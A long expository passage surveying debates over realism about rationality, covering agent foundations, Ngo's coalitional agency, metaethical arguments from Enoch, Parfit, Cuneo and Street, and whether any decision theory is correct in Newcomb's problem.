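Shah wanted to know what anyone could build with such a theory. A programmer who writes "x + y" in Python can rely on getting the sum without thinking about how the machine adds. Other programmers can rely on her program in the same way, and after many such layers they have a search engine. This works only because each layer behaves almost exactly as the people building on it expect. Shah therefore judges whether a theory is "real" by whether its predictions are precise and accurate enough for people to build further layers on it. The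 inputs can be complicated, as long as people can estimate them well.

Shah thought that people can use a less precise theory to draw conclusions only about things directly related to it. For example, doctors can explain that overusing antibiotics makes them less effective because resistant bacteria survive and multiply. This explanation is useful, but it is only one step from the theory. Search engines depend on logic gates, the simple circuits from which engineers build computers, but there are too many layers between them for anyone to explain a search engine in terms of gates alone. Shah doubted that a theory of rationality would ever support so many layers. He was interested in AI, where a theory of ideal agents would have to change machine learning before it could affect the systems people build.

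A participant in the discussion objected that people do build on imprecise theories. Management advice seems to raise the productivity of firms in developing countries, and the founders of the United States designed a government after long debates about liberty. Shah replied that these examples were one layer above the theory, and that his doubt was about work two or more layers above it. The participant answered that layers can be designed to tolerate errors, as when a computer keeps working after some of its transistors fail. Shah agreed that this would help, but said it requires knowing how large the errors could be, and he would be surprised if a theory of rationality came with narrow enough limits on its errors.

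### What "unreal" meant

Some of this disagreement turned out to be about words. When Demski said that biologists should want the theory of evolution, Shah first thought he meant an understanding of what makes particular animals fit. Shah did not object to natural selection and genetics, which he thought made very precise predictions. He later corrected his comments to say so.

They had also meant different things by an "unreal" theory of rationality. Demski had in mind something like population genetics, which is mathematical but relies on unrealistic models, while Shah was thinking of something closer to political theory. Daniel Filan, who was also in the discussion, described Shah's version as a world in which theories of rationality could be only about as precise as theories of liberalism or explanations of why the industrial revolution began in England. Demski said he would reject that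 view, and that it would make a big difference if it were true.

Demski and Shah then agreed that a better question was whether there is a theory of rationality precise enough to build layers on. Shah guessed that there isn't, and took Demski to think that there is. Neither had much direct evidence, because nobody had such a theory to try out.

Ngo concluded from the exchange that he had conflated two questions: how lawlike intelligence is, and whether it is still well defined when taken to the limit, as "perfect rationality". Fitness is a good concept, but he doubted that "perfect fitness" makes sense. An animal with perfect fitness might live forever and have infinitely many young, and biologists probably wouldn't have discovered evolution by thinking about that animal. In 2020 he said this was closer to what he had been trying to say in his original essay.

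Demski replied that much of his institute's research was about agents with limited computing power and how they improve. But he accepted that the researchers mostly started from idealized rationality and tried to make it more realistic. Ngo thought this would achieve little if the ideal was incoherent. His worry also applies to decision theory, because an agent who follows CDT or EDT exactly can do any calculation the theory requires, however long.

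### Looking for the theory without experiments

Even if Demski is right that there is a theory to find, it isn't obvious how to look for it. In *Agent foundations* (2025), Alex Altair describes his own attempt, which is almost entirely mathematical even though the agents he studies exist in the world. He reads maths books and tries to state and prove theorems, and he has never felt that he needed to do an experiment next.

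Altair takes the theory of computation as a model. A computation is the same whether it runs on brass gears or silicon chips, so once mathematicians had the right definition, they could prove important results without checking them against a machine. People worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had built a quantum computer. Altair doesn't think Archimedes could have done the same for ordinary computing, because he had no experience that would have led him to the idea of a computing machine, but thinks someone in Charles Babbage's day, the nineteenth century, could have. Altair thinks researchers now have enough experience of agents but lack an understanding of what they already know.

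The critic who wrote the longest reply to *Agent foundations* thought that computation might be a lucky exception, since many ideas make intuitive sense but only some have turned out to have a neat formal theory. In the critic's view, people remember the elegant mathematics that later proved useful and forget the much larger amount that didn't. The critic also thought that Altair was missing some important data, because people behave like agents in only some ways, and a theorist can't find out which ones by thinking alone. Another reader replied that most experiments don't prove useful either, and that Einstein, Galileo and others developed some of the most important concepts in science largely by thinking.

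Altair answered that he hadn't meant to rule out all contact with reality. He constantly worries about whether his assumptions match the world, and he intends to apply his theory once he has one. After a little over three years, he had nothing to test because he didn't yet have a theory that made strong claims. He wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more years.

Readers also corrected one of his historical examples. He had written that Alan Turing developed the theory of computation to build better computers. They pointed out that Turing's 1936 paper was an attempt to solve a problem in pure mathematics, and that engineers found uses for it later. If anything, this makes computation a more striking precedent for a structural realist, since Turing found a simple and powerful theory of something he hadn't set out to explain. But it is still only one precedent. Altair's method makes sense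 if agency resembles computation, and the critic objects that nobody has yet shown that it does.

### Ngo changes his mind

In a comment on Altair's essay, Ngo wrote that his position had changed dramatically over the past few years. He now endorsed something very close to the realism about rationality he had criticized, though he would have to reread his old essay to say exactly how close. He thought people should treat sociology, ethics and related subjects much more like physics, whereas in 2018 he had used sociology as his example of a subject where that approach would fail.

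It isn't clear how much weight this should carry. Ngo gave no argument in the comment, and when someone asked for one he could only link to the closest thing he had written. He also endorsed another reader's description of a rich field of "thinking-studies", which already includes Turing on computation, Darwin on evolution and Pascal on probability. Ngo would rather call it the study of intelligent agency, and would add game theory. But that reader thought that even asking what a "theory of agents" would be like half-assumed a wrong answer. They didn't expect the field to end in a final theory, so what they described, a field with many good theories, is less than a structural realist hopes for.

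In 2025, after leaving OpenAI, Ngo set out to find a single mathematical framework for how agents understand and influence the world. He wanted it to be "scale-free", meaning that it should apply equally well to parts of a person's mind, whole people, companies and countries.

He doesn't think expected utility maximization is that theory. It works well for one-off choices from a fixed list of options, but he sees two problems when agents learn over time. First, the theory keeps beliefs and goals entirely separate, whereas real agents use the same concepts for both. When someone's idea of success changes, what she believes about her career and what she wants from it may both change. Second, agents often pick up habits by trial and error without knowing why the habits work. It is hard to describe such an agent as choosing each act because of what she believes and wants.

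Ngo found a partial remedy in active inference, a neuroscience theory in which the brain constantly predicts what it will sense. When a prediction fails, the brain can either revise it or act to make it come true. A goal is a prediction that is harder to revise than to make true. The theory thus describes both beliefs and goals as predictions, and Ngo says it includes expected utility maximization as a special case. But as far as he knows, it doesn't cover what happens when goals inside the same agent compete or bargain with each other.

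### Coalitional agency

His proposal, coalitional agency, is to think of every agent as a group of smaller agents that compete and cooperate, each of which is a group of still smaller ones. He uses an example about cake to explain why this departs from expected utility.

Alice and Bob each care only about how much cake they get, and each values ten cakes exactly ten times as much as one. They want to combine into a single expected utility maximizer. According to a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, under assumptions that look reasonable, the combined agent's utility must be a weighted average of theirs. Suppose that Alice's utility has weight w, Bob's has weight 1 − w, and there are 10 cakes, of which Alice gets a. The combined utility is

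w × a + (1 − w) × (10 − a) = 10(1 − w) + (2w − 1) × a.

This is highest when Alice gets all the cakes if w is above 1/2, and when Bob gets them all if w is below 1/2. If w is exactly 1/2, the combined agent is indifferent between all the splits, and the smallest bribe could change its choice. No weighting makes it prefer five cakes each. Alice and Bob could toss a coin for all the cakes, but an expected utility maximizer never prefers a coin toss between two options to both options, and whoever lost the toss would have a strong reason to back out.

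Ngo thinks the trouble comes from having no way to respect Alice's and Bob's interests separately once they have combined. He would instead have them agree on a decision procedure in which neither can gain by cheating. A familiar example is that one of them cuts the cake and the other chooses a piece.

He imagines something similar inside a single mind. Its parts would bet against each other about what will happen, bid for the right to carry out their plans, and vote on what to value. The betting odds would serve as the whole agent's beliefs, and the result of the vote as its goals. Ngo hypothesizes that expected utility maximizers who bargained over how to make decisions together would often end up with roughly this arrangement.

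If he is right, structural realism could be true even though none of the familiar decision theories is final. Followers of CDT, EDT and FDT all maximize expected utility but disagree about how to calculate it. Their dispute over Newcomb's problem would then be about which version of a special case is right.

Several readers defended expected utility. One pointed out that if Alice values cake in proportion to the amount, she would gladly take a 50% chance of slightly more than twice as many cakes, so she should be happy with a combined agent that gives every cake to whichever of the two original agents is easier to supply. Another argued that two agents who combine should want an arrangement that neither could improve on without making the other worse off, and that exactly these arrangements produce an expected utility maximizer.

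Ngo accepted the first point for ideal bargainers. In practice, he said, each side would have reason to misstate the costs, and anyone who discovered that no more cake was coming would have reason to break the deal. He answered the second with the example of a marriage. In theory, a couple could avoid all inconsistency if one spouse made every decision and gave full weight to the other's wishes. Few people would trust anyone with that much power, so couples divide up the decisions and put up with some inefficiency.

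Wei Dai suggested that the second reader's arrangement may still be available to agents who can prove to each other what they will do. He described a procedure in which two AI systems jointly supervise the construction of a successor that both can trust. Ngo thought this would help only if the agents' goals were written out explicitly, which they aren't in a neural network that nobody can interpret. Ngo called his own proposal vague and tentative, and was looking for collaborators with strong mathematical skills to make it rigorous.

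## The view that there are facts about what one rationally ought to do

Even if Ngo found his framework and it described every successful agent, from a part of someone's mind to a country, a person could still ask whether she ought to reason the way it describes. A normative realist thinks this question has an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. Garfinkel mentions a survey in which about twice as many philosophers favoured realism as anti-realism.

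Most of the realists he discusses hold a strong version of the view, on which normative facts are not natural facts. Their usual argument comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore. Someone choosing between two careers might know how happy each would make her, how many lives she could improve with the money, how disappointed her parents would be, and what she would decide if she thought about it for a year. She could still sensibly ask, "Given all this, what should I do?" If that question has an answer, it seems to be a further fact, beyond the ones she already knows.

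### What deliberating assumes

David Enoch starts from the experience of deliberating. In his example, a law student is choosing between law and philosophy. The choice is hers, but it doesn't seem to her that she also decides which option makes the most sense. If it did seem that way, she could pick a career as arbitrarily as she picks one of twenty identical cans of soup.

In *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism* (2007) and a later book, Enoch built an argument on this. Alex Worsnip, in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*, sets it out roughly as follows:

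1. If we can't do without something in a project that we can't rationally opt out of, we are justified in believing that it exists.
2. We can't rationally opt out of deliberating.
3. We can't deliberate without irreducibly normative truths, meaning truths about what to do that don't boil down to facts of some other kind.
4. So we are justified in believing that there are such truths.

Enoch models his argument on the case for believing in electrons. Physicists believe in electrons because their best explanations mention them. But it's possible that the best explanations are usually false, and we can't rule this out without relying on the same kind of inference. Enoch answers that we can't give up trying to explain things, and that trusting good explanations is our only hope of succeeding. He thinks deliberation is just as unavoidable, so anyone who accepts electrons on these grounds should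 accept normative truths too.

Worsnip thinks the comparison between explanation and deliberation fails. Inferring that the best explanation is true is a large part of explaining, but people who deliberate don't infer that whatever deliberation presupposes must exist. The law student compares salaries and thinks about her father. To choose a career, she doesn't need the philosopher's further argument that, since she is deliberating, there must be normative truths.

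In his review of Enoch's 2011 book *Taking Morality Seriously*, Andrew Sepielli raises a different worry, that deliberators might feel that there are right answers without being committed to believing it. Similarly, a stick in water looks bent, but someone who knows about the illusion isn't committed to believing that it is bent. Sepielli also mentions evidence that people are more confident of success while carrying out a plan than when they step back and consider it. The extra confidence is useful because it keeps them from repeatedly stopping halfway, but it doesn't oblige them to stay confident afterwards. Deliberators may need to feel that there are right answers for a similar reason.

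Another objection to Enoch's argument, from Tristram McPherson and David Plunkett, is that a belief could be indispensable to a project we can't give up and still have no connection to truth. In *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification*, Mikayla Kelley accepts this objection and tries to repair the argument. Kelley argues that for creatures with bodies, deliberating about what to do is part of finding things out. For example, someone who wants to know where to buy lion's mane mushrooms may have to decide whether to visit the farmers' market, how to get there, and what to do about a car accident blocking the road. If we need normative truths to deliberate, then we also need them to inquire successfully, and inquiry does aim at truth.

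Kelley's version is an improvement, but it still depends on the claim that deliberators need facts independent of their attitudes. The mushroom hunter could be looking for the best way to get what she wants. Even the law student could be trying to find out which career fits what she would care about most after thinking it over. She could discover this or get it wrong, even though it depends on her attitudes. She can still ask whether she should care about those things, as Enoch would say, but it is less clear that she has to.

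### Doubting all reasons at once

Derek Parfit, whose book *On What Matters* is Garfinkel's main source, pointed out that nobody could have decisive reasons to believe that there are no normative truths. If someone had such reasons, it would be true that she had them, and that would itself be a normative truth.

Parfit didn't claim that this refutes the sceptic. He allowed that a sceptical argument might succeed even if it undermined itself. One can consistently suppose that there are no normative facts, and therefore no fact that anyone ought to believe this. But the sceptic can't consistently tell the rest of us that we are making a mistake we have reason to correct, if she means this in the realist's sense. Garfinkel adds that realism may also undermine itself, if reasoning that seems correct leads people to doubt it, but he thinks this problem is less severe.

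Parfit also thought that some philosophers who rejected these truths hadn't understood what they were rejecting. In *Normativity* (2006), he retells a story from the philosopher Richard Hare. A young Swiss guest of Hare's read a book by Camus and concluded in despair that nothing matters. Hare got him to agree that when people say something matters, they are expressing concern about it. He then pointed out that the guest was concerned about several things, and the next morning the guest ate a hearty breakfast.

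Parfit noticed that Hare never told his guest that some things, such as suffering, do matter. Hare thought there was no such truth, only the fact that people care about things. He said he couldn't understand what it would mean for values to be objective, and that he had never met anyone who could. Parfit replied that Hare didn't understand one use of the word "matters". It is hard to see how either could have persuaded the other, since Parfit held that the concept of a reason can't be helpfully defined in other words.

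### What one ought to believe

In *The Normative Web* (2007), Terence Cuneo argues that if there are no moral facts, there are no facts about what it is reasonable to believe either. He holds that there are facts about what it is reasonable to believe, and concludes that there are moral facts. His argument challenges the many people who are suspicious of moral facts but readily accept that it is unreasonable to believe the earth is flat.

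Cuneo supports this mainly by arguing that the usual objections to moral facts apply equally to facts about what it is reasonable to believe. Moral facts are supposed to bind people whatever they want, but the flat-earther is also supposed to be unreasonable whatever he wants. Moral facts don't seem to fit into a scientific picture of the world or to explain much of what happens in it, but physicists don't need the fact that the flat-earther is unreasonable to explain anything either. And people disagree endlessly about which religious beliefs are credible, just as they do about morality.

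One could reply that people ought to follow the evidence only because they want to know things. Cuneo answers with an example of a corrupt goal. In a version of his example, I want to always believe the worst of you, but I see you rescue some children from a fire and can't help concluding that you are brave. My belief is justified even though it frustrates my goal.

A reviewer of Cuneo's book thought there was an easier response. When we say that smoke is a reason to believe there is a fire, we may mean only that smoke makes fire more probable, which is an ordinary fact about smoke. The reviewer imagines a book about catching fish that is read first by highly intelligent cows and then by highly intelligent seals. The cows admire its accuracy but have no use for it, while the seals use the same facts as guidance. Facts about evidence may guide us because we all have an interest in getting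 things right, much as the seals have an interest in fish.

Chris Heathwood also thinks that facts about reasonable belief reduce to ordinary facts and that moral facts don't, a view that *Defending the Moral/Epistemic Parity* disputes. But even if Heathwood is right about belief, it is hard to reduce facts about rational choice in the same way, because there can be evidence that a box is full but not evidence for an intention to take it. One-boxing has the higher expected utility on the evidential calculation, and two-boxing has the higher on the causal one. These are ordinary facts too, but neither determines which calculation the agent should act on.

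This makes Cuneo's argument a problem for the people Dai said he meets most often, who are realists about rationality but not about morality. Garfinkel thinks nearly all the standard objections to moral facts work just as well against a fact that people should satisfy their own preferences. Someone who rejects moral facts because they are metaphysically odd therefore needs to explain why a fact about the correct decision theory would be less odd. She could reject moral facts for a narrower reason, such as a particular theory of where morality comes from, but the objection that "there's no place in physics for an ought" applies to rationality too.

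### Atheists and the true god

Garfinkel wrote *Realism and Rationality* because he was puzzled by the rationalist community, an online movement of people interested in reasoning well. Its members often called themselves anti-realists, yet they seemed to treat Bayesian updating as correct and other ways of forming beliefs as mistaken, and they argued about whether causal, evidential or functional decision theory was correct. Garfinkel thinks no decision theory can be correct unless there are normative facts. He said he was mostly just confused, but the anti-realists reminded him of an atheist who keenly follows a debate about which god is the true one.

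He considered whether "should" might have an ordinary definition that would make sense of these debates, and he used a strange offer to show why he doubted it. A dying man cares only about pleasure and pain. The devil offers him a year of certain torture in return for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a trillion years of equally intense pleasure, plus a lollipop. If the year of torture counts as −1 and the lollipop as some small amount s, the expected value of accepting is

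−1 + (1/10¹²) × (10¹² + s) = s/10¹².

The lollipop gives accepting the higher expected value, so an expected utility theorist tells the man to accept. A theorist who favours caution tells him to refuse, because if he accepts he will almost certainly be tortured for nothing. If "should" just means "would maximize expected value", then the expected utility theorist has stated a tautology, the cautious theorist has made an elementary mistake, and they have no real disagreement to discuss. Defining "should" as "what someone who wins would do" doesn't help, because the man might win or lose.

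One commenter thought that anti-realism was less common in the community than Garfinkel supposed, and cited a 2016 survey about morality. Only 9.5% of respondents thought that moral statements are neither true nor false, and 5.1% thought that they are all in error. Garfinkel conceded that his impression might have been skewed. But the survey supports him more than those figures suggest, because only 17.7% chose the option on which moral truths are independent of minds. Most of the rest thought that moral truths depend on people's opinions or on what they would accept after deliberating. Whether these respondents count as realists depends on whether realism requires only that some "should" claims are true, or also that their truth doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes.

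The most popular reply to *Realism and Rationality* came from a reader called ESRogs, who thought that "should" was shorthand. When a physicist says two things happened at the same time, she means at about the same time for someone on the surface of the earth, even though relativity rules out absolute simultaneity. Likewise, "You should update by Bayes' rule" might mean that doing so will give you the most accurate beliefs, and that the speaker thinks accurate beliefs are in your interest. ESRogs expected that no precise definition would capture everything people want from "should", but people can still use an imprecise word to communicate.

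Ngo made a related point about advice. "If you want to murder someone without getting caught, you should plan carefully" is a claim about what helps murderers avoid getting caught, and the speaker needn't approve of murder. Garfinkel agreed that people often use "should" in this way. But he didn't think this use could explain debates about decision theory, because the two sides already agree about the results of taking one box or two. If only their attitudes differ, their disagreement is like one person preferring tennis and another preferring soccer.

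The physics comparison may work against the people who use it. Two physicists who disagree about whether events were simultaneous will stop once each has said which observer she has in mind. If "should" were shorthand in the same way, an evidential and a causal decision theorist ought to stop arguing once each has said which "if" she is using. They have said so and still argue, so either they are confused about what they are doing or they think there is a further question about which "if" to use when choosing. Garfinkel pointed out that this doesn't make realism true, since the debates may not be about anything.

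Lukas Gloor, an anti-realist who also commented, wanted realists to face a harder case than claims that everybody accepts. His example was aliens who don't expect the future to resemble the past. He had never seen a convincing account of what they are doing wrong that didn't assume the point at issue. He also couldn't see the use of a concept of reasons that go beyond anything a person could find convincing. Garfinkel answered that usefulness wasn't the test. He argued that a man who happily abuses his partner should believe that abuse is wrong because the belief is true, even though he would get no use out of it, and admitted that he had nothing deeper to say.

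### Coherence and reasons

So far "rational" has covered two different things. Structural rationality means having attitudes that fit together. Suppose a woman intends to catch the 9:15 train, believes she will miss it unless she leaves now, and doesn't intend to leave now. We can see that something has gone wrong without knowing whether she has any good reason to catch the train. Substantive rationality means responding to reasons. A man who believes that the moon landings were staged may have adjusted all his other beliefs to match, so that his attitudes fit together, but the evidence is still against him.

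Parfit gives an example in which acting rationally differs from doing what one has reason to do. A woman believes that she can escape a poisonous snake only by running away, when in fact she will survive only if she stands still. Given this belief, it would be irrational for her to stand still, but she has no reason to run and a decisive reason not to.

John Broome, in *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), treats rationality as a set of requirements on how attitudes fit together. On his account, the traveller is required only to avoid a certain combination, which she can do either by leaving now or by giving up on the train. Broome believes that people ought to satisfy such requirements, but admits he can't prove it.

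In *Why Be Rational?* (2005), Niko Kolodny doubted that people have any reason to be coherent as such. Suppose a man intends to poison his neighbour and believes that he must first buy poison, but doesn't intend to buy any. His attitudes are incoherent, and he has an excellent reason to drop the plan, which is that it would kill his neighbour. It is hard to see what further reason coherence would give him. Kolodny thought coherence seems to matter because, when a person's beliefs imply that she has a reason to do something, it seems to her that she has that reason.

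Worsnip holds in *Fitting Things Together* (2021) that both kinds of rationality are genuine and that neither reduces to the other. On his account, a combination of attitudes is incoherent when it is part of their nature that anyone who holds them all, and clearly sees that she does, will tend to give one up.

If Worsnip is right, a realist about rationality could be right about coherence and wrong about reasons, or the other way round. For example, coherence might have a short, exact theory, while the reasons for and against a career in law might be as miscellaneous as they look. If Kolodny is right, there could be definite facts about which attitudes are coherent even if no one has a reason to be coherent.

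Decision theory seems at first to require only coherence. It takes an agent's credences and utilities as given, so wanting to count blades of grass isn't irrational by its standards. The laws of probability also leave her initial credences largely open. So if there is a fact about which initial credences are right, it must depend on more than coherence.

Newcomb's problem is less clear to classify. A one-boxer can have consistent beliefs and preferences. A causal decision theorist could say that the one-boxer's mistake is substantive, because she ignores a good reason to take the second box, namely the thousand dollars in it. But then the dispute is about reasons, though it seemed to be about formal structure, and the correct decision theory depends on the sort of fact that Enoch and Parfit believe in.

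### Natural selection and normative intuitions

Even if there are such facts, people need a way to discover them, and philosophers rely heavily on intuition. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), Sharon Street argues that realists can't explain why those intuitions should be trustworthy.

Street begins with how natural selection has influenced what people value. A creature that took danger to its life as a reason to do something would run off cliffs and leave few descendants. People nearly everywhere think that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Chimpanzees seem to feel a similar pull towards helping those who have groomed them or shared food with them. Street thinks that our ancestors evolved basic tendencies to feel that something is called for, and learned to put them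 into words and question them much later. Street doesn't think that genes encode full judgements like "I ought to help those who help me".

A realist then has to explain how these pressures are related to the normative truths. If they are unrelated, evolution could have pushed us towards the truth only by a remarkable coincidence, and most of our judgements are probably wrong. The realist could instead say that natural selection favoured ancestors who could grasp normative truths, but Street thinks this is bad science. Parents who felt a strong pull to feed their children left more descendants, and biologists can explain why without appealing to any truth about whether parents should feed their children. According to Street, anti-realists avoid the problem because they think normative truths depend on our attitudes.

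Street's Darwinian argument is about values, but it seems to extend to rationality. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) records the common response that if the argument disproves realism about reasons for action, it also disproves realism about reasons for belief, a conclusion many people find incredible. The two cases differ somewhat, since our ancestors did better if their beliefs about lions were true, so selection plausibly favoured accuracy in those beliefs. But this doesn't show that selection favoured accurate beliefs about what one ought to believe.

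Intuitions about Newcomb's problem look especially vulnerable. In nearly every choice our ancestors faced, the act with the best effects was also the act that gave the best evidence of a good outcome, so they had no occasion to evolve a sense of which act to choose when the two differ.

Realists have several replies. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, agrees that realists must explain how we know normative truths. His answer, as Sepielli describes it, is that selection pushed us towards valuing what helps us survive, so if survival is good, selection pushed us roughly towards the truth. Sepielli wondered what entitles Enoch to assume that survival is good. Knut Olav Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that realists can accept one side of Street's dilemma if a particular normative claim is true and the other side if it is false. Skarsaune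 concludes that, either way, the dilemma adds nothing to realists' existing worries about knowledge.

Richard Yetter Chappell's *Knowing What Matters* (2012) probably gives the best reply, which develops a comparison of Parfit's. Suppose a despot orders us to show that a clock is right without assuming anything about what time it is. We can't do it, but that is no evidence that the clock is wrong. In the same way, we can't show that our normative beliefs are reliable without relying on some of them. Parfit conceded that if evolution had produced most of those beliefs, this would count strongly against them, and he tried to show that it hadn't. Chappell thinks this was a mistake, because if evolution didn't produce them, some other natural cause did, and that cause would be no more guided by normative truth. Realists should deny that the origin of a normative belief is enough, on its own,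 to discredit it.

Street compared the realist to someone who insists, with no independent evidence, that she has won the New York Lottery. There are countless coherent sets of values, so on the realist's view, Street argued, ours are unlikely to be the right ones. Chappell answers that we give every lottery ticket the same chance because we know how the draw works, whereas no draw selected the normative truths. He thinks it overwhelmingly more likely that pain is bad than that it is good, and he sees nothing incoherent in that. The objection that he ought to be less confident, even though his attitudes fit together, is a claim about substantive rationality. A critic who thinks this claim holds whatever anyone's attitudes are is herself a realist.

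Chappell's reply shows that a realist can hold her view without contradicting herself, but it supports some beliefs better than others. Almost everyone already believes that pain is bad, whereas one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about Newcomb's problem. If each side trusts its own intuitions by default, each can give Chappell's reply to the sceptic, even though at most one of them is right.

Garfinkel is sympathetic to realism, but he wasn't aware of anyone, including Parfit, who had really answered Street. He thinks the most serious problem for realists is how we could know normative facts. Natural selection couldn't have directly favoured accurate normative intuitions, he says, so it is extremely hard to explain why ours should have anything to do with the facts. He notes that a realist could accept this and say that the facts exist but nobody can detect them, which most people would find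 absurd.

Realism would be easier to defend if normative facts were natural facts, because people could then investigate them in roughly the way they investigate anything else. But Garfinkel thinks that claims about what people should do are obviously a different sort of claim. Philosophers talk about a divide between "is" and "ought", but not about one between "is" and "is made of wood". Ruling out natural facts leaves him with facts that our ancestors had no evolutionary reason to detect. Street's argument, he writes, "pretty much just seems to work to me". He still reasons about what to do as though realism were true, because he thinks that if we gave it up, there would be very little left to say.

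## The view that no decision theory is the correct one

People who deny that any decision theory is the correct one still have much to say about what to do, and they don't all deny the same claim. Some deny that a single theory is correct, either because "better" has too many meanings or because different people and purposes call for different theories. The philosopher Allan Gibbard rejects normative realism, but he helped develop causal decision theory (CDT).

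### Eight meanings of "better"

*Decision Theory Anti-realism* makes the most direct argument against there being a single correct decision theory. The essay accepts that in everyday life we can compare two decision theories by checking which leads to better outcomes for the agent, but argues that this method fails in exactly the cases where the theories disagree. An agent does whatever her brain and the laws of physics lead her to do. To ask how she would have fared under a different theory, we have to imagine that something about the world was different, and we could change any of several things.

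The essayist lists eight things someone might mean by saying that theory X is better than theory Y:

1. If a miracle overrode the agent's nature at the moment of choice, she would do better if it made her choose as X prescribes than as Y prescribes.
2. Actual agents who more often choose what X favours do better than those who more often choose what Y favours.
3. Actual agents who adopt and apply X do better than those who adopt and apply Y.
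4. If the miracle came earlier, while the agent's makeup was taking shape, she would do better with a tendency to choose what X favours.
5. An early miracle of this kind would do her more good by making her apply X than by making her apply Y.
6. Agents whose makeup inclines them to adopt X when they think about it do better.
7. Programmers who write agents that reason their way to X's choices produce agents that do better.
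8. Programmers who are themselves inclined to believe X produce agents that do better.

CDT wins Newcomb's problem on the first meaning. The predictor studies the agent and fills the boxes, and then a miracle makes her act against her nature. The predictor forecast what she would do without the miracle, so the forecast may be wrong. Whatever the opaque box holds, she gets $1,000 more if the miracle makes her take both boxes than if it makes her take only the opaque one.

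The second meaning involves no miracles, and we just compare average winnings. One-boxers take home far more than two-boxers, so EDT wins. The essayist remarks that this is essentially the definition of EDT.

It takes stranger predictors to separate the other meanings. The essayist suggests ones who punish people for applying a particular theory, or punish machines because their programmers believed it. If a predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who reasons by EDT, a person who takes one box on a hunch can get rich while a convinced evidential decision theorist can't. EDT could then win on the second meaning and lose on the third. (Some decision theorists would call this an unfair test.)

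The essayist argues that once we settle on a meaning of "better", there is nothing left to debate. If it has the first meaning, anyone who prefers EDT in Newcomb's problem has made a mistake in arithmetic. Until we settle on a meaning, arguing about the best decision theory is like arguing about the best programming language. A realist thinks it is like arguing about the chemical structure of benzene.

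One reader thought the essayist should have questioned the word "outcomes" as well. He imagined buying a used luxury sedan on Monday for $10,000. On Tuesday he trades it and $5 for a Harley-Davidson, on Wednesday he trades the Harley and $5 for a sports car, and on Thursday he sells the sports car back for $9,995. He ends up with no vehicle and $15 less than he started with. Decision theorists usually take such a loss as a sign of irrational preferences, but he got to drive three vehicles. If people can also care about how they decide, including how risky or complicated the method is, the best method could vary a lot from person to person.

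### Falling past the fifth floor

The essayist gives an example for people who feel they don't need a definition of "better" because they can walk through Newcomb's problem and see who ends up with more money. Suppose you have fallen off the Empire State Building, are passing the fifth floor, and must decide what to do. Followers of Floating Decision Theory agree with causal decision theorists about everything else, but here they choose to float gently to the ground. Floating is a better outcome than hitting the pavement, but nobody would count this in the theory's favour, because floating isn't something you can choose.

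The essayist thinks Newcomb's problem has a less obvious version of the same flaw. If a predictor can be sure what you will choose, it was never physically possible for you to choose anything else. The problem therefore requires us to treat the choice as free while assuming that it isn't. The laws of physics constrain every other choice in the same way, apart from some quantum randomness, but we can usually ignore this safely.

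A commenter replied that decision theory is about how to handle the choices you face. If floating were an option, you should take it, and the fact that the option never comes up is not a flaw in a theory. We can still talk sensibly about what you should do if you suddenly remember that you are wearing flying boots. Another commenter compared human decisions to those of robot cars. A programmer can read the code that selects a car's next move, and that code has real effects on the road. The commenter didn't see why human decisions should be less real because they have causes too.

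The comparison with the falling man is also weaker when the predictor is fallible. By Lewis's rule, EDT and CDT conflict even if the predictor is right only 51% of the time, and an old friend might do that well. Taking one box is then no more impossible than ordering tea when your friend guessed coffee. The example is a reason to check that an option is possible before crediting a theory for recommending it, but both options in Newcomb's problem seem possible.

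The list of meanings is harder to answer. A realist could start by denying that most of them concern rational choice, since the last six are about which theory it would be good to have or to build into someone else. In *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, Chappell separates the question of which dispositions are desirable from that of which acts are rational, in response to a common assumption in the rationalist community that it is rational to act on the dispositions one would wish to have. If he is right to separate them, the realist can set aside most of the meanings. But the first two remain, and CDT does better on one while EDT does better on the other.

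The essayist says that which meaning to use depends on what we want to achieve. This is good advice for an engineer, who wants to know which machine will earn the most, but it is less useful to the agent in front of the boxes. She wants money and knows that CDT is better in one sense and EDT in another, but she still has to decide how many boxes to take.

The essayist doesn't claim to have proved that no decision theory is correct. Philosophers once discovered that people mean something more than justified true belief by "knowledge", and someone might likewise discover that all competent English speakers mean one precise thing by "better". The essayist thinks we would then learn something about our language but nothing significant about the world, and asks anyone who thinks there is more to it to say what has been left out.

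### Chemistry before the elements

Jessica Taylor, a researcher who has worked on decision theory, replied that the field might be where chemistry was before anyone knew about elements and molecules. People then had many ways of thinking about materials, from the four classical elements to the practical knowledge of cooks, distillers and metalworkers. Each was useful for something, and it might have seemed that no account could be the best one. Chemists later found an account far more accurate and useful than any before it. They still haven't worked out the best way to think about every material, but their account is clearly better than alchemy.

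Taylor thought decision theorists had already made some discoveries of this kind, including probability theory and the Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy). She expected more, partly because people were still so confused and partly because of recent progress on theories such as updateless decision theory (UDT).

Another commenter said that chemists hadn't settled what matter ultimately is and had only passed the problem on to physicists, who still don't know whether the world consists of fields, particles or something else. A more serious objection is that Taylor's comparison works only if the aim is to build useful agents or make good predictions, as chemists aim to make useful materials. A later commenter pointed out that many people argue about decision theory for a different reason. For example, some argue that evidential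 decision theory gives us reason to cooperate with similar beings in distant parts of the multiverse, whom we can never influence. They seem to be asking what it is rational to do, and a useful abstraction wouldn't settle that question. Taylor's comparison therefore supports structural realism more than it supports normative realism.

A commenter called Guy thought that researchers would eventually rank decision theories, much as computer scientists compare models of computation. He expected some theories to be "straight up better" than others for anyone with the power to implement them, though he didn't expect a complete ranking. The commenter who had criticized Taylor's comparison asked what "better" meant here, since that was the point in dispute.

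Guy could answer that the choice of meaning doesn't matter if one theory beats another on every reasonable meaning. Someone who always picks the option with the lowest expected utility will do badly on all eight, unless a predictor has decided to reward her for it. So the essayist's argument doesn't imply that all decision theories are equally good. But it does imply that CDT and EDT can't be ranked this way, because each does better than the other on one of the first two meanings.

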